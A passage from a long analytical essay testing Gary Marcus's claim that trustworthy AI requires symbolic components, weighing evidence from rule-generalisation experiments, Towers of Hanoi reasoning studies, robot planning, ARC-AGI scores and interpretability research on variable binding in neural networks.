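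Only a trustworthy system without symbolic components would refute the claim that trustworthy AI requires them. If any code counts as symbolic, no such system can exist, because a language model needs software even to draw its next token, and every company adds more software around the model. Successful hybrids don't establish the claim, since a component can be present in every successful system without being necessary for trustworthiness, as billing software is in commercial chatbots.

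Marcus's definition of neurosymbolic AI was broad from the start. In 2020 he already counted AlphaGo and Google Search as hybrids, years before language models with tools became common products. He also claimed a similar vindication before the leak, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. This history weakens some critics' claim that he once argued language models were the wrong approach, then retreated to his current position and now claims credit whenever one runs a program.

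This clears him of moving the goalposts, but a definition that was always too broad to exclude anything is no easier to test than one that became so. The more serious problem is the slide between readings. The success of Claude Code supports, at most, the whole-system reading. The programme Marcus set out in 2020, with its built-in frameworks for time, space and causality, needs much more than that. (His opponents have a similar problem. Mossel (2026) argues that claims of human-level general intelligence in language models also fail the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be open to refutation.)

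Two repairs would make the thesis testable. The first is to count code as a symbolic component only if it works on the content of the task, by looking up a fact, running a calculation, searching among options or blocking an action. Code that multiplies the network's weights, draws tokens or displays text would not count. This rule is close to Garcez's exclusion of the programming language, and it lets an experimenter switch off the symbolic components. The second is to fix the standard of trustworthiness in advance, in terms of behaviour rather than architecture. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) does this for AI agents. It expects designs that couple a language model to a symbolic verifier to suit its criteria, but notes that a purely neural agent could in principle meet them, so the prediction remains empirical.

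With those repairs, each reading has something to fear.

The strongest version of Marcus's thesis is the built-in reading, which holds that symbols must be inside the model. A conventional language model with external tools would refute it by behaving correctly at a known, high rate across its conditions of use, including unfamiliar ones. Claude Code, Marcus's favourite example, is such a system. He does not think it is trustworthy yet, but the closer it comes to being trustworthy, the weaker the built-in reading becomes.

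On the whole-system reading, a network that met the same standard with every tool, database and checker switched off would refute the claim. Success in one narrow field would not be enough, since Marcus's claim concerns open-ended conditions. Successes in many fields that had once seemed to need tools would still weaken it.

The functional reading is the hardest to refute, because its defenders can say that any system which handles all values correctly must "in effect" be binding variables, which makes the claim true by definition. To avoid this, they need a test that examines the system's internal states. For example, a network might read that Ann gave Ben the book and answer that Ben has it. If it binds people to roles, researchers should be able to find the internal states that link Ann to "giver" and Ben to "recipient", swap them, and see the answer change to Ann. It would count against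 the functional reading if a network handled new names and new sentences reliably, but thorough searches found no states that behaved this way. This evidence could never be conclusive, because the researchers might have looked for the wrong thing.

### Isolating the contribution of the symbols

The usual comparison is between a model with tools and the same model without them. The model with tools tends to do better, but the two also differ in other ways. The model with tools often gets more computation, more attempts and feedback on its mistakes. It also has to write the problem as a program, which might help even if the program were never run.

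A better experiment would give one model the same tasks in three conditions. In the first, it reasons only in words. In the second, it writes Python and a second copy of the model predicts what the program would print. In the third, it writes Python and an interpreter runs it. If the success rates were 70%, 78% and 95%, then 8 of the 25 percentage points gained would come from writing programs and consulting a second copy, and 17 from exact execution, which only symbolic machinery supplies.

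A test of the thesis would have to give each condition the same amount of computation, include unfamiliar kinds of input, and run each task many times, since the thesis is about dependability rather than average scores. Each condition would also need a model trained for it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that developers reportedly tune some models for particular harnesses, and a model that has always had a calculator may do badly without one because it lacks practice.

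DeepMind ran a simpler test of this kind in 2017 on AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. With tree search, it was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use to compare strength. The network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. With that gap, the weaker player should expect to win about one game in 200,000. Search therefore made the player much stronger, even though the network had learned from games played with search.

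A gap between the text and execution conditions shows that symbols help a particular model, but the thesis is that no model can do without them. To test that, experimenters would have to repeat the comparison on successive generations of models. If results in the text condition kept getting closer to those in the execution condition and reached the required standard, that would count against the whole-system reading. If they levelled off well below the standard while results in the execution condition did not, that would be the best evidence so far for the reading.

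Testing whether the symbolic module must be built into the model requires a different experiment. Researchers would train two models of equal size on the same data, one with the module and one without, then give both the same tools and test them on unfamiliar inputs. If the ordinary model met the standard with the tools alone, the module would be unnecessary.

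## Applying a rule to cases outside the training data

Much of the case for premise 4, that training alone will not produce symbol manipulation inside a network, comes from a small experiment. Marcus trains a network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. The examples in his 2020 paper are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, each paired with itself as the right answer. The trained network copies other even numbers correctly, such as 0110 and 1110. But when given odd numbers, it typically changes the final 1 to 0, turning 0011 into 0010, 1001 into 1000 and 1111 into 1110. People who see the same examples copy the final 1.

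### Why 1111 becomes 1110

The network is a multilayer perceptron, a basic design in which every unit has a separate weight for each of its inputs. The failure is easiest to see in a version with no layers between input and output. Each of the four output units then has four weights, one for each input digit, and a bias, an adjustable number that does not depend on the input. The unit multiplies each digit by its weight, adds the results and the bias to get a total z, and converts z to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An output above 0.5 counts as a 1.

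With the usual measure of error for such units, training changes each weight by

learning rate × (right answer − output) × input.

Suppose the last output unit starts with its weights and bias at 0, the learning rate is 1, and the first example is 1010. The total is 0, so the output is 0.5. The right answer is 0, so the error is −0.5. The bias and the weights from the first and third digits fall to −0.5. The other two weights stay at 0 because their inputs were 0. If the network now receives 1111, the last unit's total is −1.5 and its output is 0.18, which counts as a 0. Further training pushes this output closer to 0, since the right answer for the last unit is 0 in every example.

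To copy a final 1, the network would need a large positive weight from the fourth input digit to the fourth output unit. But that digit is always 0 in training, so each update to the weight is the error times 0, and the weight never changes. Learning to copy a 1 in the first three places adjusts only the weights of the first three output units, so it doesn't help the fourth unit copy a 1.

Hidden layers don't solve the problem. The weights from the fourth digit to the hidden units never change either, so any effect the digit has on those units comes from the weights' random initial values. The last output unit also learns to output 0 whatever the hidden units' values. In experiments published in 1998, Marcus found that adding layers or enlarging them didn't change the result.

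The four examples fit the rules "copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" equally well, so they don't determine which answer is right. People choose the first rule because they assume all four places work the same way, but nothing in the network's design contains that assumption.

### Two ways to repair it

A designer can supply the assumption by making all four places share one weight w and one bias b, so that each output depends only on the digit in the same place. What the network learns from the first three places then applies to the fourth. If training gives w = 10 and b = −5, a 1 in any place produces 0.993 and a 0 produces 0.007. The network copies 1111 correctly, and 10101 too, although it was never trained on a five-digit number. Image-recognition networks similarly share weights across the picture, and a transformer applies the same weights to every token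 in a text.

The other repair is to add a copying path, which sends each digit straight to the output, so the network learns only a correction to add to it. For this task the best correction is zero. The weight from the fourth digit still gets no updates, which is why the original network failed, but if the weights start close to zero, this one stays there and the final 1 passes through almost unchanged.

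Neither repair adds a rule, a database or a program, so the example shows that one common design lacks an assumption the task needs, not that neural networks in general need symbols. Marcus partly anticipated this, writing that "any number of solutions can be hacked together" for this task and that a network's success depends heavily on how its designer represents the problem. A network that received each number as a single quantity instead of four digits would only have to learn the line y = x, which also holds for odd numbers.

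But a weaker version of Marcus's point still holds. Somebody had to build in the assumption that the places are alike, and a shared weight does resemble an operation over a variable, because it treats every place in the same way. This supports the functional reading, but it supports the built-in reading only if a repeated weight counts as symbolic machinery, which few engineers would accept. A designer also has to know in advance which things are alike, which is difficult in practice. Marcus mentions a mathematical network that could correctly add as many as six ones but failed at seven. Whether large networks with broad training close such gaps by themselves has to be tested by experiment.

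### New commands and new numbers

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran an early experiment of this kind on language in 2017. In their test, SCAN, a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Networks that had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and the single word "jump" almost always failed on "jump twice". (Lake and Baroni later got a standard transformer to pass such tests by changing how they trained it.)

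Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the idea to large language models in *GSM-Symbolic* (2025). They turned 100 school mathematics problems from a well-known benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. A program with the right formula for each problem would do equally well on every version. The models' accuracy varied between versions, and it fell when only the numbers changed. In another test, they added an irrelevant remark to each problem, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, although the strongest models lost much less.

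The tests that change only the numbers in a problem are better evidence for Marcus than the kiwi problem, because they leave the rule the same. The kiwi problem tests whether a model can tell that a fact is irrelevant, which a system with flawless arithmetic could still get wrong.

### The Towers of Hanoi

Much of the same Apple team then produced the most widely discussed result of this kind, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps, on four puzzles they could enlarge without changing the rules. The best known is the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. One method works for any number of disks: move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the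 largest to its destination, then move the others on top of it. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples from each model at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer for most models, and a simulator checked every move. The reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models began to collapse at seven or eight, and accuracy then fell to zero. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which would not happen with a program that follows the method.

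The fastest reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the experiment mostly measured how much a model could or would write. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for 13 disks needs roughly 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But a solution for 12 disks would fit, and the models failed with far fewer. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early, citing a replication in which one model wrote that it was stopping to keep the answer short.

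That explanation doesn't account for wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first illegal or mistaken move usually came around move 40 of 255, long before length was a problem. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, restarting it each time from the position it had reached. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies of it taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

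Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, was stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Apple's team had tested six or more pairs with a boat for three, which is impossible, and had scored the models as failing. The team later dropped these cases but said its conclusion stood because models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. The results from Dellibarda Varela and colleagues weaken that defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person boat that Apple's team had used for three pairs, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled only with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

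Marcus dismissed the replies, and in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* he described Lawsen's paper as an error-ridden, AI-generated joke. Lawsen does credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, and had to correct the calculation of token limits. But the paper's objection about impossible puzzles was right.

The objection most relevant to the thesis comes from Lawsen, who asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, though he ran only a few trials, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to study reasoning, and compared using code to a student using software in an exam on integration. That is a fair reply for a study of reasoning, but someone deciding whether to rely on the system just needs the right moves. For that purpose, Lawsen's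 result supports the whole-system reading, because an ordinary interpreter runs the program without slips. It also counts against the built-in reading, because the model that wrote the program had no symbolic module. The result suggests that the model has the general method in some form but fails when it has to apply that method hundreds of times in a row.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain how that could happen. They propose that a transformer's attention mechanism is slightly inaccurate, and that its small errors build up over a long task until one tips the model into a wrong token. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy is

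1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 4% at length 500. So a model can seem to have mastered a task and then collapse, without any point at which it loses the rule. The full formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and prompt. It fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, but failed completely on one. Apple's team had shown that the collapse persists when software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing at random. This rules out bad luck in the draw, but not errors of the kind that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which arise inside the network.

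If they are right, the collapse is not evidence that the models lack the rule, though a user who needs 255 correct moves is no better off. An ordinary program doesn't accumulate errors in this way. Software outside the model can also control the model's errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the puzzle with 20 disks, over a million moves, without a mistake. The system gave each move to the model as a separate task, discarded suspicious answers and took votes until one answer was ahead by a set margin. The model chose every move, but conventional code split up the task and counted the votes.

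All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models have long since overtaken them, so the results don't show how many disks a model from late 2026 could manage without code.

### A robot with a planner

Marcus thought a robotics experiment from Tufts University vindicated Apple's work. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of controlling a simulated robot arm that plays the Towers of Hanoi with numbered blocks. One was π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The other was a hybrid that inferred the rules of the task from demonstrations and wrote them in a formal planning language. A standard planner used these rules to work out the sequence of moves, and small neural networks then located the blocks and carried out each move.

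| Success rate | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |

The hybrid trained for 34 minutes on 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, whereas π0 needed about 40 hours of further training on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games, and used about 80 times as much energy.

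The three-block result is weaker evidence about planning than it seems. Three blocks take seven moves. If the moves succeed or fail independently, a robot that gets each one right 99% of the time will finish 93% of games (0.99⁷), and one that gets each right 87% of the time will finish 38%. The experiment found similar rates, 95% and 34%, so the hybrid's steadier handling of the blocks could explain nearly the whole gap. Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures to imprecise movement.

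Four blocks are a better test of generalisation. By the same arithmetic, π0 should still have finished about six of its 50 games (12%), but it finished none. It seemed to be repeating the three-block game, an error much like turning 1111 into 1110. The first block goes to the right-hand platform when there are three blocks and to the middle one when there are four, but π0 kept heading for the right.

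The version of π0 that received correct plans made the same mistake, even though each instruction specified where to put the block. This version counts as a neurosymbolic system under the broad definitions, since it took its instructions from an external planner, but it did not complete a single game because it couldn't follow the plans.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on the conclusion drawn from it. π0 had advantages, including extensive earlier training, and it had practised the same three-block task used in the test. But π0 is a general-purpose model, while the hybrid was made for tasks like this one. People had labelled the transitions between its demonstrations, and the designers filtered its observations so that each skill received only the relevant blocks and their positions relative to the gripper. This built in the same sort of assumption as shared weights did in the copying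 task. Marcus concedes that the hybrid is "purpose-built" and that a general system would have to work out what it needs each time. However, more data might not have been enough for the neural system to succeed. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which introduced the hybrid design, the neural systems chosen for comparison failed at Hanoi even after 500 full demonstrations.

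A large general model can also do much of the planner's job. When Duggan and colleagues showed GPT-5 pictures of the starting and final positions, 84% of its plans were optimal and the other 16% were invalid. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans. An 84% success rate is too low for a factory, where a dedicated planner costs almost nothing to run, but it is well above what the comparison with π0 suggests.

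A closer comparison tests a model with added symbols against the same model without them. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this by giving a vision-language-action model an explicit plan and a pointer that tracks the current step. The success rate rose from 71.2% to 76.5% on a standard set of simulated tasks, from 45.4% to 51.8% on a harder set held back from training, and from 40% to 60% on a real robot. These gains are useful but far smaller than the gap in the Hanoi experiment, and some may come from extra practice, because the new system also learned from its own successful attempts.

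### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, use a new rule for every task, unlike a puzzle such as the Towers of Hanoi, which has one famous rule. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new grid. The format is the same as in Marcus's copying task, but nobody can build the right assumption into the network in advance, because the rules are different every time. Case and Danger (2026) explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the second version, ARC-AGI-2, left out puzzles that brute-force search could solve and usually combines two or more rules in each task. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each task in it, and ARC Prize, which runs the tests,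 reports record scores only on tasks that it doesn't publish.

In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Eighteen months later, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Smaller systems improved almost as fast. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's contest for programs that run without an internet connection rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

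These results are strong evidence against the claim that neural networks can't apply an unfamiliar rule to an unfamiliar case, but they don't quite settle the matter. Although each rule is new, the format is now familiar, and developers can train on any number of similar puzzles. A system with 95.8% accuracy also fails about one task in 24, on puzzles that an ordinary person can do.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Scores on it depend heavily on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% and 62.7% respectively in September. ARC Prize explained the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness passes on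 only the notes that the model saves, whereas the adapted one preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* presents this as a reason to discount the higher score. But the adapted harness gives the model a better memory of its own work and doesn't reason about the game, so the gap is poor evidence that a symbolic reasoner raised the score.

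ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", since he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. The observation suggests that writing rules down is useful, but the model produced these rules itself, which fits the functional reading better than a programme of designing rules into the system. Marcus added that the key question was how robust the ability is, and that he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks.

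Purely symbolic systems can still solve some of the grid puzzles, at very little cost. Case and Danger built AlexNot, which searches for short programs that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. The search is evolutionary, varying and selecting candidate programs with guidance from hand-written pattern-matchers, and anyone can read the final program. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 each, using 30 seconds of processor time. OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, but the comparison is loose because AlexNot's designers could look at the public tasks. When they combined AlexNot with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, above the previous year's winning score of 24.03% but far below the best neural models of late 2026. Case and Danger don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

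## Whether networks learn symbol-like structure on their own

In 2022 the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to Marcus in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They accepted much of what he says about symbols and wrote that everyone in deep learning agrees that human-like AI must be able to manipulate them, but they denied that anyone has to build the ability in. They argued that people invented words, numerals and maps to cooperate, and that each child learns to use them, so a network could learn too. They thought a hand-built symbolic module would be a bottleneck. Its steps are also all-or-nothing, so they provide no gradient for the usual training method to use.

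Browning and LeCun admitted that the networks of the day did not manipulate symbols reliably. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel, binding the right properties to the wrong things. Browning and LeCun saw this as a problem that could be overcome, because they think symbolic reasoning comes in degrees.

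Marcus called their essay a "monumental concession" and answered that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He said that how a system acquires symbol manipulation is a separate question from how it works afterwards. He had never ruled out learning, and his 2001 book treated it as unlikely but not impossible. He distinguished systems that have symbol manipulation built in, such as programming languages, from systems that can learn it and systems that can't. The deep learning of 2022 seemed to him to be in the last group, since even Google's Minerva still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

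Marcus's answer is fair as history, because LeCun had co-written the 2015 call to replace rule-based symbols with operations on vectors. But if a learned hybrid counts, Marcus can claim only that trustworthy AI needs something that functions like symbols, not that developers must build it in. He also argued that a system can't learn at all unless something is innate. This is true of every learner, so it supports the case for symbols only if the innate part is symbolic.

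LeCun did not accept the label either. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, he raised the question of whether networks need a specific mechanism for symbols and answered it himself: "Absolutely not!" People, he added, have patterns of activity in neurons rather than discrete symbols. (Nor does he think language models are enough. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him telling an audience that they are not the future of AI.)

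A network that handles symbols well might implement symbol manipulation, with internal states that function as variables and bindings, or it might reach the same answers another way, such as by relying on resemblance to the many examples it has seen. Both can produce identical outputs, so researchers have to change the internal states and see what happens to the answers to tell them apart.

### Practice at combining words

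Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, whose networks had failed on "jump twice" in 2017, published a more successful experiment in 2023 using meta-learning, which Griffiths, Lake and colleagues explain in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). Meta-learning gives a network a long series of small tasks, each with its own study examples and test questions, whereas ordinary training gives it only one task. In one of the small tasks, "dax" might mean a red circle, "wif" a green circle and "dax fep" three red circles, and the network would have to work out "wif fep". Because the words would mean something else in the next task, memorising their meanings is useless, and the network gets practice at combining words instead.

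After this training, a standard network inferred and combined rules much as people do. It also matched the variety in people's answers better than purely symbolic models did, because people take shortcuts that strict rules don't capture. This is a success for psychologists, who want to model people, but a mixed result for reliability, because a reliable system shouldn't reproduce human mistakes. We also can't tell from the answers alone whether the network implemented the rules or found a substitute.

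Griffiths and colleagues think networks have undermined the old argument that only a mind made of symbols could combine ideas as people do. But they point out that the networks learned this ability from data that symbolic systems generated, including language, computer code and mathematics. In that sense the networks didn't learn it entirely on their own. None of the three readings counts the source of this data as a symbolic component, because all three concern what is in the finished system.

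### Tags for who lives where

Suppose a language model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and has to say which city Bob lives in. The pairing holds only for this text, so the model can't have stored it in its weights. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models attach matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to the things that belong together. The tags work by addition:

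vector at a word = vector for the name or country + vector for the tag.

"Alice" and "France" carry the first tag, "Bob" and "Thailand" the second. To answer, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts. They then added it to one country's vector and subtracted it from the other's, which swapped the tags but left the countries unchanged. In a version of Meta's LLaMA with about 30 billion weights, accuracy before the swap was 99% for questions about the first person and 100% for questions about the second. After the swap it was 0% and 3%, as expected if the model now paired each person with the other's country. When they also swapped the people's tags, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

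This is close to the test of internal states that the functional reading needs, but the evidence has limits. The mechanism appeared only in sufficiently large models, and on one question-answering task the models bound things differently. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) also found that binding depends on a part of the vector that encodes order of appearance, so the tags seem to mean something like "first mentioned" and "second mentioned".

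McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for a more general structure. They started from the tensor product, an old proposal for storing roles in vectors. If Ann is (2, 5) and Ben is (3, 1), a network that only adds them gets (5, 6) whoever gave the book to whom. The tensor product method multiplies each person's numbers by those of a role before adding the results. If the giver is (1, 0) and the recipient is (0, 1), the first two numbers of the total describe the giver and the last two describe the recipient. "Ann gave Ben the book" becomes (2, 5, 3, 1), and with the roles reversed it becomes (3, 1, 2, 5). In a real network, the role vectors are less simple and a further transformation scrambles the result, but the same structure can still be present.

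To test this, McCoy and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and English grammar. They then replaced the model's own vectors for each problem with vectors computed from the equation. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. They could also make precise edits. When they subtracted "clever, describing the object" from a sentence about a spy who helped a clever poet and added "clever, describing the subject", the model responded as though the spy were the clever one. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

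They conclude that the model approximates a symbol system but isn't quite one. Some of the failed edits may reflect flaws in their equation, but another experiment supports their conclusion. They trained a second network to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector that GPT-OSS forms at the final full stop, and it got 71% exactly right. It had never trained on the equation's cleaner version of those vectors, but it got 96% right when they gave it that version, so the original vectors contained the structure along with some noise.

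An orderly representation also doesn't guarantee that a network will handle new combinations correctly. In an experiment Kim and Linzen published in 2020, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop the orderly representation only for combinations in its training data.

### A rule and the data that teaches it

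The infants in Marcus's experiment recognised the pattern of "la ta ta" in new syllables. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, on the same kind of problem. Each prompt contained two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern, made of arbitrary tokens, and a third, incomplete example. The model completed the third example correctly in 95% of cases.

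The researchers traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. Heads in the early layers compare the tokens in an example and label the last one as an A or a B. Heads in the middle layers use these labels to predict whether an A or a B comes next, and heads in the late layers retrieve the actual token. To check this, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token was an A in one and a B in the other. Copying the relevant heads' output from one run into the other pushed the answer towards the other rule. Disabling heads in any of the three groups quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero when the researchers started with the most important heads, but only after nearly all the heads were disabled when they started with the least important. The labels were not perfectly abstract,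 because they kept traces of the particular token, which may be why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether the transformer supplies Marcus's innate ingredient. Yang and colleagues noted that attention has a built-in way to compare tokens and separates the information used to find something from the thing it finds. Li and Webb trained small networks on the ABA and ABB task with such features removed. Their main measure was the flip rate, the share of prompts where exchanging the internal labels for A and B switches the answer to the one the other rule would give. The flip rate stayed at 100% in two altered transformers and about 90% in a third. It was also 100% in a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and is the type of network that turned 1111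 into 1110.

The variety of the training data made the difference. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5% for networks trained on two rules and 95% for networks trained on ten. Li and Webb conclude that data matters and architecture doesn't, but the claim about architecture is too strong. Their perceptron used the same vector for a token wherever it appeared, and had connections that carry values past each layer unchanged. These two features resemble the shared weights and the copying path that repair Marcus's network.

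Another of their experiments matters more for trust, because nobody could have told from ordinary test scores whether a network had learned the rule. Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which each token always appeared as an A or always as a B. These networks were nearly perfect on ordinary test questions, but their flip rate was close to zero, compared with 98% when tokens could fill either role. They had learned which tokens go where instead of the rule. When the tokens' roles were reversed, the networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, though with a large enough vocabulary, even this training produced networks that passed.

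### A shortcut that survived

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied how a small transformer learned to follow variables. They trained it from scratch on 450,000 programs, each with 16 lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", followed by a question such as what z equals. Finding the answer could take up to four steps, and the programs also contained chains of assignments that were irrelevant to the question.

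At first the network guessed and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, where long chains tend to begin, and its accuracy jumped to 56%. Much later it learned to trace the chain, and it ended above 99.9% on programs it hadn't seen. Wu and colleagues located the parts of its vectors that hold numbers and variable names. Swapping those parts between programs changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names. The network's method also worked well beyond the training data, on chains of 13 steps, provided the answer was not on the first two lines.

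The exception exists because the network never dropped its first-line shortcut. It built the general method on top of the shortcut and used it when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. This did no harm in programs of the usual length, but when Wu and colleagues varied the length, accuracy on first-line answers fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The network could follow a chain three times longer than any in its training, yet it often missed an answer on the first line because the program had a few extra lines.

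### Exact and approximate rules

A Python interpreter keeps a table of variables and values, so the same look-up works for any line and any length of chain until the memory runs out. Wu and colleagues searched their network for such a table and did not find one. Their best attempt to read off all the variables' values recovered 31% of them. The network seems to pass along only what the question requires. This is efficient, but nothing about the method determines the range over which it works.

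Reliability requires a known, high success rate rather than perfection, so a learned mechanism that was right 99.99% of the time everywhere would qualify. Knowing the rate is the harder part. The range of a programmed operation is usually plain from its code, whereas people have to discover the range of a learned one by testing it in the right places or taking the network apart. Wu and colleagues thought to vary the number of lines, but a large model has endless things to vary. Griffiths and colleagues cite cases in which capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone led language models to give unsafe answers. Taking networks apart is slow. The analysis of GPT-OSS on six narrow tasks took more than 3,000 hours on high-end chips, and McCoy and colleagues had to guess in advance which roles to look for.

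How much a network's departures from strict rules matter depends on the task. McCoy and colleagues think they may be useful for language, because much of language is a matter of degree and a network can blend rules with looser patterns. But Swarat Chaudhuri, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told *Communications of the ACM* that he wants money that leaves one bank account always to appear in another, even if the bank's software has neural networks in it. A network that had only nearly learned this rule would not guarantee that.

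These results count against the built-in reading. Premise 4 is that training on more data will not produce the machinery of variables inside a network, but for simple rules it can. A defender could make the weaker claim that training won't produce it dependably. The experiments don't settle that, since they used either small networks and simple tasks or language models from 2025 or earlier.

The evidence fits the functional reading better. Several networks that had to bind variables have internal states that do so, and Li and Webb's networks without such states failed as soon as the familiar pairings changed, as the reading predicts. These results do not show that every trustworthy system must work this way.

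If the argument is about the whole system, the evidence gives a reason to add symbolic components more than it proves they are necessary. A model that binds variables to values only approximately may still write "z = q" correctly in Python, and an interpreter can then follow the chain of assignments without the mistakes the model might make.

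## World models: written down or learned

A system that binds a variable to a value must also update the binding when the value changes. If Ann gives Ben the book and Ben leaves it on a train, a system that answers questions about the book has to replace one binding with another each time. Premise 2 of Marcus's argument is that reliable behaviour needs an internal model the system can update in this way. He called it the strongest and most central claim of his 2020 paper.

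### States, transitions and updates

A world model has three parts: a set of states, which are the different ways things can be; transitions, which give the state that each event leads to; and an update rule, by which the system changes its own record when it learns of an event. When the number of states is finite, mathematicians write a transition as δ(q, a) = q′, meaning that event a turns state q into state q′.

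Marcus's dry-cleaning prompt, which GPT-2 got wrong, shows what this involves. Dropping the clothes off yesterday moved them from their owner to the cleaner's. Much of the difficulty is in working out what has stayed the same since then. The owner has "yet to pick them up", and a night passing doesn't move clothes, so they are still at the cleaner's. GPT-2's answer, "at my mom's house", is a likely place for clothes but doesn't follow from these events.

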